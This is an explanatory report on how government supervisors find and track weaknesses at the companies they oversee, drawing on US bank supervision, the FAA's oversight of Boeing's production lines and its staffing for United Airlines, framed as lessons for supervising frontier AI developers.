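# How government supervisors monitor technology providers, and what this means for overseeing frontier AI developers

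## How government supervision works, from finding a weakness to confirming the repair

Under government supervision, public officials continuously oversee named companies and can demand information from them and require them to repair weaknesses. Governments supervise banks, airlines, aircraft manufacturers and nuclear power plants this way. Some have begun to supervise, or are considering supervising, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Here, "supervisor" means the government body and "provider" means the company it oversees, whether that company builds aircraft, runs software for banks or trains AI models.

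Much of the theory of supervision comes from banking. In the United States, examiners were visiting banks before anything like the modern rulebook existed (Tarullo 2022, *Bank Supervision and Administrative Law*). Supervision differs from both rulemaking and enforcement. A rule applies to a whole class of companies and stays the same until someone amends it, and the Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* justifies supervisors on the ground that no set of rules can anticipate every risk. An enforcement lawyer proves a past violation and seeks a penalty, while a supervisor keeps returning to the same company. Tarullo, who oversaw supervision as a Federal Reserve governor, describes a continuing exchange in which officials point out practices that may be unsafe, often where no rule covers them. These communications do not legally bind the bank, but it usually complies because the same officials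 rate it, can move to formal orders, and control approvals it will eventually need.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills reduces supervision to the power to gather non-public information and the discretion to act on it. He notes that with this discretion, officials may decide arbitrarily and companies may not know how to comply. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore reserves supervision for cases where no other kind of regulation is adequate. Even in those cases, legal powers achieve little without people to use them. A supervisor therefore needs monitoring capacity, meaning the staff, skills, legal access, data systems and procedures to find weaknesses and see them repaired.

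### The supervision cycle

Supervision begins with a list of the companies under the supervisor's authority, which supervisors do not always have. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, also examines technology companies that serve banks. According to *Significant Service Provider Examination Program* (2025), an audit by the FDIC's Office of Inspector General, a comprehensive inventory of those companies was still among the improvements the agency reported in April 2025.

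Supervisors next rank the providers, because there are never enough inspectors. US banking agencies consider how many banks a technology company serves, the assets of those banks, the volume of payments and how easily a bank could find a replacement. The providers they class as significant each serve anywhere from 10 to more than 4,200 banks. Inspections combine visits with desk work. *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US agencies for Congress, describes on-site examinations and the off-site systems that track each bank's financial condition between them. At large banks, examiners review particular functions and business lines throughout the year.

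A finding is a weakness or breach that the supervisor has recorded and told the provider about. Some findings concern an isolated mistake, such as one unsigned maintenance record. A systemic finding concerns a fault in how the provider works, such as having nobody check whether mechanics sign the records.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, calls its formal findings "matters requiring attention". Its internal manual, *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), requires examiners to set out the concern, its cause, its likely consequence, the corrective action they expect and the bank's commitment to carry it out. A root cause is the underlying reason for a finding, which the provider must remove to keep the finding from returning. If examiners cannot identify the root cause, they must direct the bank to look for it.

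The bank writes a remediation plan, which commits it to fixing the weakness and lists the steps and dates. The OCC also requires the plan to name the people responsible. If managers cannot commit to a plan during the examination, they have 30 days after receiving the written finding to do so. Examiners then usually assess progress every quarter.

Once the bank reports that it has done the work, the finding is "pending validation" until the work has been checked. If the bank misses its deadline or the repair doesn't work, the finding is "past due". The supervisor closes the finding when it decides that the provider has repaired the weakness, ideally after checking that the repair works.

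If a finding is not closed, supervisors can escalate from requests to stronger measures such as formal orders, fines or limits on business. In US banking, the usual next step after a finding is an informal agreement, such as a memorandum of understanding. Written agreements, cease-and-desist orders and fines come after that. Supervisors rely largely on judgement to decide when to escalate. The GAO lists ten factors that Federal Reserve examiners consider, including the number of open findings, their severity and management's record of making repairs on time. Supervisors can escalate too late, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. Aviation follows a similar sequence. The compliance policy of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2021) calls for root-cause analysis, then a documented and verified repair, with enforcement possible if the deviation recurs.

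### How a closed finding returns

An invented case shows what can go wrong. On 11 March 2024 examiners visit Larkfield Systems, which runs payment software for 300 banks. They find that 41 people who no longer work there can still log in to the system that releases payments. The supervisor records a finding on 2 April. Larkfield attributes the problem to human error, saying that an administrator overlooked some departures. Its remediation plan, dated 30 April, commits the head of IT security to delete the 41 accounts, write a new procedure and retrain the administrators by 31 July. On 9 August Larkfield's internal auditors confirm that the accounts are gone, that the procedure exists and that everyone has signed the training register. The supervisor reads their report and closes the finding on 6 September.

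The human error occurred because Larkfield's personnel system doesn't record when contractors leave, so administrators hear of a departure only if a manager remembers to email them. Managers remember for some weeks after the training, but by winter they have stopped. On 15 September 2025 the examiners return and find 37 live accounts, none of them on the original list. This is a repeat finding, meaning it is similar to an earlier one that the provider was supposed to have repaired. It arose because the plan treated a systemic weakness as an isolated mistake.

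An examiner who had asked in April 2024 why the administrator overlooked those departures would have reached the personnel system. Testing alone might not have helped at first. If someone had tested the accounts of July's leavers in August, the repair would probably have passed, because managers were still sending their emails. The same test in January would have failed. How long a supervisor waits before closing a finding therefore matters a good deal, and American bank supervisors have changed their policy on this.

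Under the OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2014), a bulletin the agency has since rescinded, a finding stayed open until the bank had shown that the repair lasted. This wait was called "pending validation", and the 2026 manual forbids it. Examiners must close the finding once they have validated the repair, and they must rely substantially on the bank's internal auditors if those auditors have a satisfactory rating and have checked the repair. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) gave Federal Reserve staff much the same instruction in April. Staff are not to test whether a repair lasts, but if it does not, they are to issue a new finding or take more forceful action.

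There is a reasonable case for this policy. A bank that has repaired a fault should not carry an open finding for another year while examiners redo its auditors' work, and the examiners may have better uses for their time. But the policy relies heavily on the next inspection. Larkfield's second batch of accounts was discovered only because somebody checked the same thing again. If inspections are rare, or the supervisor has moved on to other risks, a recurring fault may go unnoticed until it causes a failure.

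A similar case to the invented one occurred in aviation. The Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG, 2021) audited how FAA inspectors handled maintenance breaches at American Airlines, and concluded that the FAA lacked effective controls to ensure the airline's repairs addressed root causes. Inspectors did not accurately identify the root cause in 171 of 185 cases between March 2016 and March 2020, according to Aviation Week's *Inspector General Audit Finds FAA Inspection Shortcomings*. In 121 cases the stated cause was "human factors", although FAA guidance calls for a more specific cause. Five of the 18 maintenance inspectors the auditors interviewed had no formal training in root-cause analysis.

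Aviation Week's *Inspector General Report Faults FAA Maintenance Oversight Process* reports that the 185 cases led to 394 corrective actions, and that FAA inspectors closed at least 20 of these before the airline had finished the work. Inspectors may close an action early if follow-up inspections then confirm the repair, but faults in the agency's database made it hard to tell whether those inspections had taken place. Boeing's repeated production faults pose the same problem on a larger scale.

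### What supervisors can see, and how they can lose their independence

Inspections give supervisors the most direct view of a provider, but a fairly narrow one. Inspectors see a sample of the work on the days they are present, and a provider that knows the date can make its work look better beforehand. Data from the provider covers the whole year, but the provider's own staff compile it, and a small supervisory team cannot recalculate the figures of a company with thousands of employees.

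Companies can report weaknesses that inspectors would not think to look for, but whether they do depends on how supervisors treat those that report. Under the memo by Guynn and Williams, if a bank finds a serious weakness itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, examiners will presumptively treat it as a "supervisory observation" instead of a formal finding. This rewards candour, but because observations are nonbinding, a bank that abandons the repair halfway through has broken no commitment to its supervisor.

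Complaints from staff can expose what managers conceal. But they arrive irregularly and may reflect a private grievance or the view from one department, and employees who fear for their jobs don't complain. An outside assessor, a private firm that checks a provider's compliance and reports to the supervisor, brings skilled labour that the supervisor may lack. Where the provider chooses and pays the firm, however, the firm has an incentive to keep the provider satisfied. It also examines only what its terms of reference cover. OCC examiners may insist on an independent consultant to review a bank's past records only if they lack confidence in management, if the bank has concealed the problem, or in other exceptional circumstances.

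A supervisor does best by combining these sources, using a complaint to decide where to inspect and an inspection to test the provider's data. Nearly all of them still depend on the provider's cooperation, and long cooperation risks regulatory capture, in which a supervisor serves the interests of the companies it oversees at the public's expense. This can happen when examiners hope for a job at the provider, or when they come to see problems as its managers do. Wills regards excessive deference as a weak form of capture, and thinks the risk is most acute where companies can pay much more than the government.

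Capture is hard to detect from the record because a captured supervisor and a good supervisor of a well-run company both close findings quickly and seldom escalate them. The industry's complaints don't show whether a supervisor is captured either. Tarullo notes the irony that banks protest excessive supervision while academics have repeatedly argued that banks capture their supervisors.

### Auditing the supervisors

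Several kinds of public auditor examine how supervisors perform. In the United States, an inspector general is an independent office inside a government department that audits the department's own work, while the GAO audits agencies from outside. Other countries have national audit offices, such as Britain's, which reports to Parliament. The chief advantage of these auditors is that they can read confidential supervisory files, interview staff and compare what examiners did with what their procedures required. The FDIC's inspector general also keeps a recommendation open until it has confirmed that the agency completed the corrective action, so the agency goes through much the same cycle as the companies it supervises.

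For its 2024 report, the GAO compared about five years of examination records on two failed banks with the supervisors' own procedures. It also compared the escalation procedures with federal standards for internal control. Examiners had generally told the banks about their weaknesses as the procedures required, but both banks still failed. An audit like this can establish that a procedure is missing or vague, or that staff ignored it. It is much harder to establish whether better supervision would have prevented the harm, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a stricter supervisor. The GAO cautiously concluded that earlier escalation "could have helped to prevent the failures".

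The timing of audits also skews the evidence. When a bank failure causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, federal law requires the inspector general of the agency concerned to review its supervision, as Tarullo notes. Because these reviews cover only banks that failed, they can't be used to work out how often equally slow supervision did no damage. Some audits start earlier, such as the one on American Airlines, which followed reports of potentially unsafe maintenance practices, according to the news site HSToday. But that audit's figure of 171 cases out of 185 measures whether inspectors followed their guidance, not how many faults came back.

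Counts of inspections done, findings recorded and findings closed measure supervisors' activity, but not outcomes such as whether weaknesses stay repaired or outages become rarer. The FDIC OIG counted 173 examinations of banks' technology providers between 2020 and 2023. But the FDIC had set no goals that defined success, and the OIG could not conclude whether the FDIC's programme for the largest providers was effective. The OIG had already recommended such goals in December 2023 for the programme covering smaller, regional providers. The FDIC responded with measures such as clearer timelines and better tracking of overdue examinations. In August 2025 the OIG judged that these measures did not define success and again recommended goals, this time for both programmes.

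The outcomes of supervision are hard to measure, because disasters are rare and a quiet year may be luck. The rate of repeat findings is a usable substitute, since it shows whether closed findings stay closed, but it depends on how a repeat is defined. In 2014 the OCC looked back five years when deciding whether a finding was a repeat; the window is now three years from closure. Regulators are also deliberately making formal findings rarer. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) summarises a joint OCC and FDIC rule that lets examiners issue them only for imprudent practices that have caused or could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm, or that present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund, and for actual violations of banking law. OCC examiners will record lesser violations without tracking whether the bank corrects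 them. The rule takes effect on November 2, 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). A drop in findings between 2025 and 2027 would therefore not by itself show that banks had become safer.

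## The Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing's production lines

Boeing assembles the 737 in Renton, Washington, and the larger 787 in Charleston, South Carolina. The FAA approves the design of each model, then supervises production to ensure that the aircraft Boeing delivers match the design. Both lines have had repeated manufacturing faults since 2018, and in 2021 and 2022 congressional leaders asked the Department of Transportation's inspector general to examine how the FAA was dealing with them. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (DOT OIG, 2024) concluded that those processes were not effective.

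The auditors were still at work on January 5, 2024, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737-9 MAX shortly after Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier. Workers at Renton had opened the plug so that damaged rivets could be replaced, and a photograph taken after the repair shows the plug closed with bolts missing in three visible places. The FAA temporarily grounded similar aircraft, gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan and barred it from expanding 737 production until quality improved. These were strong measures, but DOT OIG had found that many of the weaknesses behind the faults had existed for years.

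### More than 300 audits in three years

The FAA calls its own inspections of manufacturers "audits". This section calls them "factory audits" to distinguish them from DOT OIG's audit of the FAA. FAA policy required at least 18 factory audits a year of Boeing and its suppliers combined, or 54 over the three fiscal years from October 2020 to September 2023. Inspectors carried out more than 300. Exceeding the minimum more than fivefold is weak evidence that oversight was adequate, because faults persisted and DOT OIG considered the minimum inadequate for a manufacturer as large and complex as Boeing.

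Managers assigned the factory audits, but inspectors decided what to look at, based on their own experience and what was happening on the production floor. A senior FAA official told DOT OIG that newly hired inspectors often have a narrow background and therefore choose areas they already know. Inspectors seldom made unscheduled visits or came outside the first shift from Monday to Friday. Boeing pressurises aircraft and moves them around the factory when fewer workers are present, so inspectors could not review that work. Boeing could also change its schedule without notice, in which case the audit would still go ahead, but the inspector could examine only the work under way at the time.

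By a rough calculation, the FAA's audits may have covered only a small share of Boeing's final assembly processes. There are more than 2,400 of these processes for the 737 and 4,400 for the 787, or over 6,800 in total. If all 300 factory audits took place in final assembly, and each examined one process that no other audit covered, the FAA would have seen 4.4% of the processes in three years. At that pace, it would need about 68 years to examine them all.

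This is generous to the FAA in some ways, because some factory audits took place at suppliers and inspectors had no reliable way to avoid repeats. But one process per audit may be too few, since FAA policy describes one type of audit as focused on a specific part, assembly or process, and another, the quality system audit, as much broader. If each of the 300 audits covered *n* processes picked at random, the expected share of processes that inspectors saw at least once would be 1 − (1 − 1/6,800)^(300*n*), or about 20% for five processes per audit and 36% for ten. However, inspectors did not pick at random, and they probably saw almost none of the tasks that Boeing performs only on later shifts.

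A supervisor doesn't need to see every process if it knows where the risk is. The FAA rated the risk at 22 Boeing facilities separately, and it consistently rated Renton and Charleston as high risk. But inspectors had no guidance on how to assess risk within a factory, so they could use the rating to decide to visit Charleston more often, but not to decide which parts of the factory to inspect. Boeing's records from the 787 final assembly plant would have helped, because they showed which areas, operators and shifts had produced work that needed redoing or replacing. According to DOT OIG, FAA inspectors neither requested nor reviewed these records when they assigned risk levels to the areas of that plant, and no FAA rule required them to.

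Inspectors also had little record of what they had already checked. The FAA's audit database tracked a process only if an inspector had found something wrong with it, and the spreadsheet that inspectors kept alongside it had the same gap. Nobody could therefore tell which processes inspectors had found satisfactory and which they had never examined. The failure rate was also impossible to calculate, since ten findings in an area might come from 20 checks or from 500, and those two cases would call for quite different responses.

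The FAA requires a manufacturer's quality system to cover 15 elements, such as the control of documents, tools and suppliers. More than 45% of inspectors' findings at Boeing concerned only two of them: manufacturing process control, and inspection and testing. Boeing may have been weakest in those areas, or inspectors may have checked them most often because they knew that kind of work best. The FAA could not tell which, because it had no record of the checks that found no problems.

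The FAA has changed some of these habits since the accident. It put more inspectors in the factories of Boeing and of Spirit AeroSystems, a Boeing supplier. A year after the door plug blew out, the FAA said it had conducted an unprecedented number of unannounced audits and that its senior leaders were meeting Boeing weekly to review performance data. Inspectors making unannounced visits still need a way to choose which of several thousand processes to examine, and DOT OIG asked for a structured plan that would cover Boeing's production comprehensively over time.

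### How recurring faults passed as isolated ones

FAA inspectors must classify each finding, or "noncompliance", as isolated or systemic. Boeing must determine the root cause of a systemic noncompliance but only has to correct an isolated one. FAA guidance describes systemic noncompliances as pervasive or repeatable, or as reflecting a breakdown in the quality system. But it does not specify how often a fault must occur to count as systemic, or what a breakdown would look like. DOT OIG called the definitions vague and circular.

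In practice, inspectors classified almost all findings as isolated. At the 737 plant, they recorded 107 findings on inspection and testing in three years and classified three of them (2.8%) as systemic. In February 2023, one inspector recorded five findings on the handling and storage of parts and classified all five as isolated. Boeing corrected them immediately, and the FAA did not ask what had caused them.

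The count of 107 does not prove that inspectors were wrong 104 times, because "inspection and testing" is a broad category and two findings in it may have nothing else in common. In a stronger example from DOT OIG, an inspector classified deficient work instructions as isolated even though Boeing used them on every aircraft it produced.

After an inspector records a finding, the FAA follows it up in a separate case-tracking system. Nearly 1,100 cases on Boeing entered this system in three years, or about one a day. Boeing disclosed about 63% of them itself, and FAA inspectors initiated the rest. FAA policy encourages self-disclosure by waiving civil penalties if the violation was inadvertent and the company reports it promptly, stops the conduct and develops a comprehensive fix to prevent it from recurring.

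The system could not track deadlines, which DOT OIG thought inspectors needed it to do. When Boeing wanted more time to find a root cause or finish a repair, it sent a letter, which the inspector uploaded to the case file. But the system had no field for the new date or for the number of extensions the FAA had already granted, so inspectors tracked these with spreadsheets and calendar reminders.

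The system also offered no easy way to find earlier cases that resembled a new one. FAA guidance requires inspectors to move to administrative or legal enforcement when a finding repeats, after comparing the regulation, the location or system, the cause and the earlier repair. Inspectors could enter all of this in the system, but much of it ended up in attached files, and they had to rely on memory to identify repeats. That was difficult with about one new case a day, so inspectors could easily miss a repeat that required escalation.

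A memo by staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) cites debris on the production floor as an example of a small problem that an inspector might notice during an FAA audit. According to DOT OIG, inspectors at Boeing kept finding debris and poorly controlled tools but did not treat these as repeat findings. They let Boeing fix each one separately, and both problems continued.

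The FAA also accepted weak explanations. At least three times, it accepted Boeing's statement that the root cause of repeat findings at one supplier was "[p]rogram mindset institutionalized inertia in the inherited legacy build process mindset". The phrase seems to mean that people were building parts the way they always had. If so, the obvious fix would be to change the habits of workers and their managers, but the corrective actions the FAA accepted dealt with inspection processes. FAA inspectors had made these decisions without consulting colleagues or management. The FAA has since started weekly meetings at which managers discuss Boeing's root causes before accepting them, but it had not made this a formal procedure when DOT OIG reported.

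FAA inspectors lose track of recurring problems in airline maintenance as well as on Boeing's production lines. In *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* (2026), Mitch Behm, the department's deputy inspector general, told Congress that inspectors who do not consistently review past data miss chances to address root causes.

Boeing's second safeguard against recurring faults was supposed to be a safety management system, a set of procedures for spotting hazards before they cause accidents. In a 2015 settlement with the FAA, Boeing agreed to set one up and use it to learn from regulatory breaches. The FAA audited the system once, in June 2021, about six months after Boeing had implemented it, and found no breaches. But when DOT OIG asked how findings from the factory reached the safety management system, Boeing replied that its quality system handled them. The two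 systems were not connected, so Boeing had no regular way to feed lessons from the factory floor into its safety management system.

### The 787's missing first article inspections

Thousands of companies make parts for Boeing's aircraft, and the FAA did not have a complete list of them. One senior inspector had independently compiled a spreadsheet of more than 700 primary suppliers, with 15 data points on each, but it left out those suppliers' own suppliers. (Bank supervisors have had similar trouble listing the technology companies they oversee.) DOT OIG had reported in 2008 that the FAA kept no supplier list. In 2014, a joint FAA and Boeing team recommended closer attention to critical lower-tier suppliers, but the FAA had no policy requiring it to act on such joint reviews and had not resolved the issue ten years later.

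The consequences were most expensive on the 787, whose fuselage Boeing assembles from large sections. Boeing requires a first article inspection of such parts to test whether the production process can make a correct part at all. The manufacturer checks the characteristics of a part from the first production run against the design. If they all conform, the inspection is "complete". If any do not, the manufacturer must correct the process and inspect another part, and repeat this until one passes. It must also repeat the inspection after certain changes, such as a new design or a move to another factory.

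Boeing delivered the first 787 in September 2011 but could later document a complete first article inspection for only one of the seven fuselage sections. Three of the four outside suppliers had no evidence of a complete inspection, and Boeing could find no records for the sections it made itself, though its representatives said the inspections might have taken place. One supplier first inspected a fuselage section in November 2016, on the 534th it had built. By November 2022 it had made three attempts, none of them complete. DOT OIG also describes a supplier whose parts failed on about 56% of the inspected characteristics in one inspection and 99% in another.

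Workers measure the gap where two sections meet. Boeing's engineers had determined that workers must fill any gap of more than 0.005 inches across a 5-inch span. The joint review team noticed excessive gaps in 2014 but did not think them significant, because Boeing was correcting them before delivery. In 2019 Boeing began to find unacceptably large gaps between two sections that it produced. In June 2020 the FAA asked Boeing to examine its whole gap-filling process. Boeing paused deliveries, and the delays eventually totaled nearly two years.

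Between August 2019 and July 2023, Boeing and its suppliers of large fuselage parts filed 37 voluntary disclosures about gaps and other manufacturing faults. Boeing reworked the aircraft it had already assembled and changed its processes, but did not carry out first article inspections to confirm that the changes worked. The FAA manager who oversaw 787 production told DOT OIG that the office had not known Boeing was using sections without complete inspections. FAA inspectors did not have to review the inspection records, and the audit database did not show whether any of them had. According to DOT OIG, nonconforming supplier parts on the 787 led to more than $5.8 billion in rework losses.

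The one section with a complete inspection was also the only one without reported manufacturing errors. This suggests a link, but seven sections are a very small sample. If inspections had no bearing on errors, the one error-free section would still be the fully inspected one by chance one time in seven. A supplier that completes its paperwork may also be more careful in general, so the inspection could be a sign of good work more than a cause of it. Reviewing the records is useful even if the inspection didn't prevent errors, because a supervisor can learn from one document that a process fails 99% of the time and cannot yet make the part.

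### Delegated authority and pressure on inspectors

The FAA lets employees of the companies it supervises carry out some of its official tasks on its behalf, an arrangement called delegated authority. Since 2009 it has granted this authority to aircraft manufacturers through the Organization Designation Authorization programme, partly to ease its own workload. A unit inside Boeing inspects aircraft, decides whether parts that deviate from the design are acceptable and, when the FAA allows it, issues airworthiness certificates. Each certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate, and Boeing can't deliver the aircraft without it.

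The members of this unit do work for the FAA, but Boeing pays their salaries. The FAA therefore requires that they have enough authority and time to do the job without pressure from the rest of the company. FAA managers told DOT OIG that pressure is most likely at the final inspection, because the certificate is the last thing Boeing needs before it can deliver the aircraft. When Boeing's unit handled these inspections, the company could present an aircraft at any time and expect an answer in time to meet the delivery schedule. When the FAA took over the inspections, it set scheduling rules that prevented this.

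An expert panel conducted more than 250 interviews at six Boeing locations for a report the FAA published in February 2024. Interviewees, including members of the delegated unit, questioned whether Boeing's reporting systems would protect people who raised safety concerns from retaliation. Such doubts weaken any arrangement of this kind, because the supervisor learns of pressure mainly from the people subjected to it.

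A 2020 law required the FAA to limit such interference, and in September 2022 the agency issued a notice requiring companies to report allegations of it. Boeing submitted changes to its procedures manual in December. More than two months later, the FAA replied that the changes were insufficient because they did not require key details of each allegation. Boeing published the approved manual in June 2023. Before then, it had taken almost six months on average to report an allegation to the FAA. Afterwards it took no more than seven days, but it still left out details that the FAA needed to judge whether Boeing's investigations were sound.

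FAA staff then had to request the missing details in writing and wait. In September 2023 the agency added another layer of review, which lengthened its time limit from 30 to 75 days. By the time DOT OIG reviewed the 34 allegations, the FAA had closed only 14, after an average of 335 days, more than four times the longer limit. The other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days. Boeing's omissions explain part of the delay, but the FAA could have insisted on the details earlier, and it chose to add the extra layer of review.

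### The request of August 2023

In November 2019, after the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, the FAA took back from Boeing the right to certify individual 737 MAX aircraft and reserved it for its own employees. It did the same for the 787 in February 2022 because of production quality problems. In August 2023, after more than 900 inspections, FAA officials asked their superiors to let Boeing's unit certify both models again. The official who drafted the request told DOT OIG that the quality of Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved.

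The official's own data suggested the opposite. DOT OIG fitted a straight line to the monthly average number of issues that FAA inspectors found per 737 inspection from December 2020 to July 2023. The fitted average rose by 0.091 issues a month, a statistically significant trend (p < 0.01) that adds up to about 2.8 more issues per aircraft over the 31 months. The FAA had done only three 787 inspections, too few to show a trend.

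Issues per inspection can rise because aircraft are getting worse or because inspectors are getting more thorough, and FAA staff may have learned where to look as they gained experience. The count also gives a scratched panel the same weight as a missing bolt. The official may therefore have had reasons for optimism that the regression does not capture. But issues per inspection were rising, and an agency that returns authority because quality has improved needs to show the improvement in some measure.

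The managers who supported the request did not know about the open investigations into undue pressure, or about the difficulties facing the FAA group that oversaw Boeing's delegated unit. Five months earlier, the FAA had put the groups that supervise Boeing under one reporting structure so that they would share such information. The managers did make one good argument to DOT OIG, which was that Boeing had made changes to protect its unit from pressure and nobody could assess those changes until the unit was doing final inspections again.

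Senior officials had not approved the request when the door plug blew out. In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell pointed out that the aircraft's fuselage had left Wichita for Renton in August 2023, the month of the request. By then, the FAA had been certifying every 737 MAX itself for almost four years, so an FAA employee must have certified the one that lost its door plug. That certification did not catch the missing bolts, which is evidence for checking work while it is still visible rather than treating final certification as the main safeguard.

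### The return of certification in 2025 and 2026

When DOT OIG asked for the criteria Boeing had to meet to regain its authority, the FAA said they existed but could not produce them. In recommendation 13, DOT OIG therefore asked for "specific and measurable criteria", including some from the FAA team that oversees Boeing's delegated unit. The FAA agreed to establish them by September 30, 2025.

Before that date the FAA had to decide whether to renew Boeing's delegated authority as a whole. In 2022 it had renewed the authority for three years instead of the standard five. The responsible FAA manager wrote then that, before the next renewal, he expected confirmation that Boeing had made effective improvements in areas such as interference, independence and the timely correction of findings. Cantwell quoted this in her letter of April 2025 and asked the acting FAA administrator whether Boeing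 had met those conditions and what the criteria under recommendation 13 were. In May the FAA renewed the authority for another three years. Aviación al Día (2025), a trade site, quotes the agency as saying that it had "closely monitored specific criteria and observed improvements in most areas". The statement does not identify the criteria or the areas without improvement.

On September 26, 2025, the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from September 29, one day before the deadline for the criteria. Boeing and the FAA would issue the certificates in alternate weeks. The agency said it made the change because it had thoroughly reviewed Boeing's production quality and because inspectors would be freed to observe critical assembly stages, examine trends and check that mechanics were following the approved design. Airways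 later reported from a conference in Singapore that FAA administrator Bryan Bedford thought Boeing still "needs to do more" before it could regain full authority. He also wanted FAA staff deeper inside the factories instead of just signing at the end.

The FAA restored Boeing's full authority to issue the certificates on July 20, 2026. The FAA (2026) explained that, over eight months, its production quality findings had been comparable in the weeks when Boeing issued the certificates and the weeks when the FAA did. It promised to continue its inspections and audits and to watch Boeing's safety management system and safety culture closely.

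Alternating weeks are a sensible way to investigate the question the managers raised in 2023. Both sides inspect aircraft from the same factories in the same months, so a general change in quality should affect them equally. If schedule pressure made Boeing's unit overlook faults, it should record fewer than the FAA. The two sides had comparable findings over about 17 weeks each, which is much better evidence that the unit was doing its job than an official's impression of steady improvement.

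The comparison, however, measures only whether two groups of inspectors find similar things, which they could do even if the quality of the aircraft each group inspected was falling. The FAA describes production quality as consistent, but its announcement contains no figures for issues per aircraft, so readers cannot tell whether the rise that DOT OIG measured has stopped or reversed. Boeing's managers also knew that full authority depended on the result, which gave them strong reason not to interfere with the inspectors, and they have less reason now.

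A criterion of the kind DOT OIG asked for might require that issues per 737 inspection stay below a stated number for six months, with no upward trend, and that no allegation of undue pressure remain open past the FAA's own time limit. Anyone could then check whether Boeing had met it. The FAA's announcements include a measured result, which is progress, but no threshold set in advance, and "comparable" could mean a difference of 5% or 30%. The FAA also did not explain in either announcement what happened to the 34 allegations. It may have more precise criteria in its files, but it has not publicly shown that the return of authority met recommendation 13.

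### The 16 recommendations

The FAA accepted all 16 of DOT OIG's recommendations and proposed a date for each. Grouped by those dates, they are as follows.

| FAA's target date | Recommendation numbers | What the FAA agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | 14 | Make Boeing report allegations of undue pressure in enough detail |
| September 30, 2025 | 1, 7, 10, 12, 13, 15, 16 | Write guidance on risk within Boeing's factories; respond formally to joint reviews; set up a process for evaluating root causes; review Boeing's safety management system periodically; set criteria for returning authority; deal with delays in handling allegations; improve communication between FAA groups |
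| March 31, 2026 | 2, 4, 8 | Plan factory audits in a structured way; clarify "isolated" and "systemic"; evaluate supplier control, including first article inspections |
| September 30, 2027 | 3, 5, 6, 9 | Assess and improve the audit database and the case-tracking system; bring suppliers and their suppliers into audit planning |
| March 31, 2028 | 11 | Train inspectors on the new guidance and systems |

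In October 2024 DOT OIG listed all 16 recommendations as "resolved but open". DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) explains that "resolved" means only that the agency and the auditors have agreed on what to do, not that the agency has done it. The same report counts 628 open recommendations across 182 audit reports on March 31, 2026, but doesn't break them down by audit, so the published totals don't show the current status of the 16 on Boeing. It refers readers to an online dashboard for individual cases. By October 2026 the target dates for 11 of the 16 had passed, and those for the other five were still to come.

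Boeing regained full certification authority in July 2026. Unless the FAA finishes early, its inspectors will not have a case-tracking system that can follow deadlines and flag possible repeat faults until September 2027, 14 months later. The FAA's main argument for returning certification to Boeing is that inspectors can now spend their time finding faults earlier in production. They will find some, and probably more than before. But until the new system is ready, they may have to rely on memory to notice that a fault has come back, in an agency that has trouble filling inspector posts. Training inspectors on the new guidance and systems is the last step, due in March 2028.

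## Staffing and training the aviation inspectors who oversee United Airlines

The FAA supervises each large US airline through a certificate management office, a team of inspectors assigned to that airline alone. In July 2025, a third of the authorised positions in the United office were vacant, according to a DOT OIG audit dated February 18, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) reports that the audit concluded the FAA's travel budget, inspector staffing and workforce planning "are insufficient to oversee safety risks".

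Several incidents preceded the audit. In March 2024 a United plane rolled off a runway after landing in Houston, and the next day a United jet bound for Japan lost a tyre on take-off from San Francisco (Yamat, 2026, *After United flights roll off tarmac, lose tires, audit finds FAA isn’t*). The FAA opened an in-depth review of the airline and ended it that October without finding significant safety issues.

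From May 2024 to December 2025, DOT OIG audited the FAA's oversight of United rather than the airline itself. It announced plans to visit United's maintenance hubs in Chicago, Houston and San Francisco (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2024). The auditors interviewed inspectors and managers, checked which required inspections the FAA office had completed and read reports of its remote inspections. The audit is therefore good evidence about the FAA's work, but only indirect evidence about the safety of United's aircraft.

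### Four inspectors for 521 aircraft

United flies about 521 Boeing 737s, which make up more than half its fleet. The FAA had four people assigned to them: one manager for avionics (the aircraft's electronics), one for maintenance and two assistants. Shepardson, reporting for Reuters, compares this with the three inspectors for United's 53 Boeing 767s. That is about 130 aircraft per inspector on the 737 and 18 on the 767.

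To have as many people per aircraft as the 767 team, the 737 team would need about 30 people. This estimate is too crude to be a staffing target, because some work, such as reviewing a maintenance programme, probably takes about as long for 50 aircraft as for 500. But managers in the office told the auditors that the 737s had the most unplanned events and differed greatly from other aircraft, especially in their avionics. The office had to borrow inspectors from other fleets to keep up.

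Four inspectors nonetheless satisfied the FAA's staffing rules. AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA’s Oversight of United’s Maintenance Practices* quotes DOT OIG's finding that they were "not sufficient to accomplish all required surveillance on the B737". This makes the vacancy rate hard to interpret, because it measures the share of authorised positions that are empty. If the rules authorise too few positions, an office can fill all of them and still be short of inspectors. An agency can also lower its vacancy rate by abolishing positions it has failed to fill.

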